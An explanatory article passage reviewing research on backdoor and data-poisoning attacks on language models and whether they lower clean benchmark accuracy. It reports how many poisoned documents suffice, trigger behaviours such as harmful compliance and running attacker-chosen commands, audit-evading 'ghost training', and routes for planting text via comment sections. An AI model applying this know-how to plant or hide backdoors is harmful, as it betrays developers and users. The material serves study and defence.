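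Researchers also check how the model behaves on prompts without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trains small models to answer simple factual questions, but to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests when a trigger phrase is present. Their clean accuracy stays at about 88% with the backdoor. In other studies, "clean accuracy" only means that the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, so a model could score 100% and still have become much worse at chemistry, for example.

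### 250 documents in models of four sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much.

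For each of these eight combinations, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which gave 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

To measure success, the researchers generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared its perplexity. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

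These runs provide little evidence about general ability. All 72 models had poisoned training data, so none could serve as a clean comparison, and Souly and colleagues report no benchmark scores for them. The text generated without the trigger shows that the backdoor was selective, but a model can write coherent text and still score a point or two lower on a benchmark than it would have without the poisoning.

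The benchmark evidence comes from a second experiment, on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released copies saved at many stages of training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from some of these copies and planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They tested one model after training it on five batches of poisoned text and then for 995 more steps on clean text.

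| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

The average change is −0.04 points. When Souly and colleagues tested the clean model themselves, it scored 1.5 points above the published figure on LogiQA, a larger difference than the backdoor made to any score. However, these results come from a single model, and its backdoor had started to fade during the clean steps.

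Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. After poisoning, some of these also set off the backdoor, but this mostly stopped after more training on clean text. When given neither the trigger nor a similar phrase, the models kept writing in English.

### A fixed count and a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For a model with $P$ parameters trained on $20P$ tokens, their share of the training data is:

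$$\varepsilon = \frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20P} = \frac{21{,}000}{P}$$

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same 250 poisoned documents worked in all four model sizes, although their share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. If the pattern continued to a training set of 15 trillion tokens, one token in 36 million would be poisoned. Nobody has shown that the pattern continues that far. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

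A smaller share should also mean a smaller loss of normal ability, since the poison displaces less clean text and has less weight in training. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out how fast the loss of ability would shrink under simple assumptions. If the loss function is smooth and training has found the best weights for clean text, a small share of poison $\varepsilon$ moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move barely raises it:

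$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_\varepsilon) - L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}k\,\varepsilon^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_\varepsilon$ are the weights without and with poison, and $k$ depends on the shape of the loss and on the poison. A share 22 times smaller would then do about 470 times less damage. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for clean accuracy in a simplified backdoored classifier.

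Real language models did not follow the square rule. Halder and colleagues trained matched clean and poisoned models and found that the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a$$

where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number. Both $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and with the stage of training. If $C$ stayed the same, a 22-fold drop in the poisoned share would reduce the damage 22-fold with $a = 1$ but less than fivefold with $a = 0.5$. Their poison was random corruption at higher rates than backdoor attacks normally use, so the measurements don't directly give the cost of a backdoor.

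Poisoning a small share of the training data doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy. In the image experiments, WaNet lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.7 points when only 0.3% of the images were poisoned. But that is almost 2,000 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

### Pretraining with clean models for comparison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and trained a clean model of each size for comparison. The models operated a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made them run a command chosen by the attacker. The poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

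Even so, the poisoned models' average score on five groups of benchmark questions stayed within one point of the clean model's at every size. With 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. Hu and colleagues then trained the models further on clean data to follow instructions and write commands. On a test of command writing, the 4-billion-parameter models with the more effective kind of poison got the first token right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model.

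This is better evidence than the Pythia comparison, because poison was present throughout pretraining and each poisoned average covers several runs. However, the clean figures come from only one run per size, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is not meaningful. On one benchmark, WinoGrande, the models scored close to random guessing with or without poison, so their scores had little room to fall.

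### Fine-tuning on small data sets

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a much smaller set of example conversations, so the same number of poisoned samples is a much larger share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, again with a switch to German as the backdoor. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

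The number of poisoned samples needed also depended on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, raising the step size to 16 times its lowest value cut that number from 90 to 20.

A related experiment tested general ability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, using a backdoor whose trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The experiment compared the original model, a version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples, and a version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned.

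| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 30 points lower than the original on ARC-Challenge, but the clean fine-tune lost even more, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the backdoor, must account for much of the drop. Souly and colleagues attribute part of it to the answer format, because their training examples had free-form answers and the fine-tuned models had trouble replying with just the letter of a multiple-choice option. They suggest that the poisoned model did better than the clean fine-tune because its training examples were more varied.

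Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the standard error of a gap between two models is around 7 points. The 25-point gap on ARC-Easy is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but the other differences between the two fine-tuned models are less than two standard errors. The table includes only one model of each kind, which isn't enough to determine whether poisoning helped.

Larger comparisons of poisoned fine-tuning mostly find no clear loss of accuracy. *PoisonForge* (2026) compares the scores of 12 models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge before and after poisoning, with a poisoning budget of 1%. Across the 36 pairs of scores, the average size of the change is 1.0 point, and 16 of the changes are slight improvements. The largest difference, 3.4 points on ARC-Challenge, is weak evidence of a real change, because it is the largest of 36 and the benchmark has 1,172 test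 questions, which makes the standard error of a gap about 2 points.

Two narrower studies found similar results. The backdoored Llama 3 models in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) keep about the same scores on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), MMLU scores fall only slightly as the poisoning rate rises. Models trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, may be an exception.

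*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that, on unmodified benchmarks, training on a poisoned data set improves scores less on every task as the poisoning rate rises. It also describes attacks that alter the benchmark as well as the training data. If the altered benchmark counts the attacker's desired output as correct, a stronger backdoor can raise the model's score. A stable or rising score is therefore reassuring only if the benchmark has not been altered.

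### Side effects in several hundred backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of backdoored models with matched clean fine-tunes. They built about 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model stop refusing harmful requests, give very negative answers, or label harmful messages as safe. In a fourth type, the model spoke negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. Poisoned samples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data, with most models at 10%. For every configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned samples.

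The backdoored models' average score across ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models' average. Scores on TruthfulQA alone changed by up to 10 points, but a 10-point change on one of four benchmarks moves the average by only 2.5 points.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so 10 points is about four standard errors for a model that gets half of them right. Scores also tended to fall in models with backdoors that stopped them from refusing and to rise in models with backdoors that made them negative, which random variation wouldn't explain well. The cause is unclear. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model improved, since training it to give negative answers might also make it more likely to reject a popular belief.

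Some backdoored models also complied with harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The backdoored version of Google's Gemma-3-12B complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 82% and 23%. A developer who tested these models on harmful requests would probably notice the problem, even if the models' exam scores looked normal.

In an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that such backdoors are unrealistic. They write that the attacks rely on cheap fine-tuning, that simple methods often damage models too much for anyone to deploy them, and that many of their backdoored models became easier to manipulate with ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They think the only backdoors worth defending against are those that would pass a normal audit, which requires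 preserving the model's abilities and reasonable behaviour.

This criticism matters for the accuracy claim because the side effects that Hughes and colleagues measured may be larger than those of a careful attack, and a damaged model is less likely to reach users. It applies less to Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, where the poison was a tiny part of a large data set and the later training was clean.

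Hughes and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning method they call ghost training, which teaches the model the backdoor on triggered prompts while penalizing changes from the original model's internal activations and outputs on clean prompts. This requires control over the training process. It worked for some backdoors that made small and medium-sized models more negative, but mostly failed to stop models from refusing harmful requests.

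On Llama-3.1-8B, the poisoned training destroyed the model's general abilities without planting a working backdoor. In one example, accuracy was 23% on ARC and 25% on HellaSwag, compared with about 55% and 78% for the clean fine-tune. Both benchmarks mostly offer four choices, so the model did no better than guessing. The same settings had worked on smaller models, which suggests that the training became unstable and that backdoors don't always cause this damage.

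### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence from systems in use. A memorandum from INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists four prominent cases of data poisoning, but two are research. One concerns attacks on Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of links to images on the web, and the other is a 2018 study of models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

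The clearest confirmed case on the list is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately fed it messages that got it to post offensive content, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The attack had no hidden trigger, and everyone could see its result. There appears to be no published measurement of how the attack affected Tay's normal accuracy.

The fourth case, the Pravda network, is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims. It is harder to classify because a chatbot that repeats one of these claims may have found it through a web search while answering, not learned it in training. It isn't a confirmed backdoor either.

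None of these cases includes a measurement of how much accuracy a deployed model lost because of a backdoor. There may be other cases, and ordinary users would see nothing to report if a backdoor worked as intended.

Planted text could plausibly reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in pretraining data. They simulated the process on saved web pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to select training data:

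$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

That is about 0.13% of pages, so an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The estimate shows that the route is feasible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor.

Even if a developer found poisoned documents in a deployed model's training data, measuring their effect on accuracy would be expensive. The developer would have to train a second model in the same way without those documents, and few developers would repeat a large pretraining run for that comparison.
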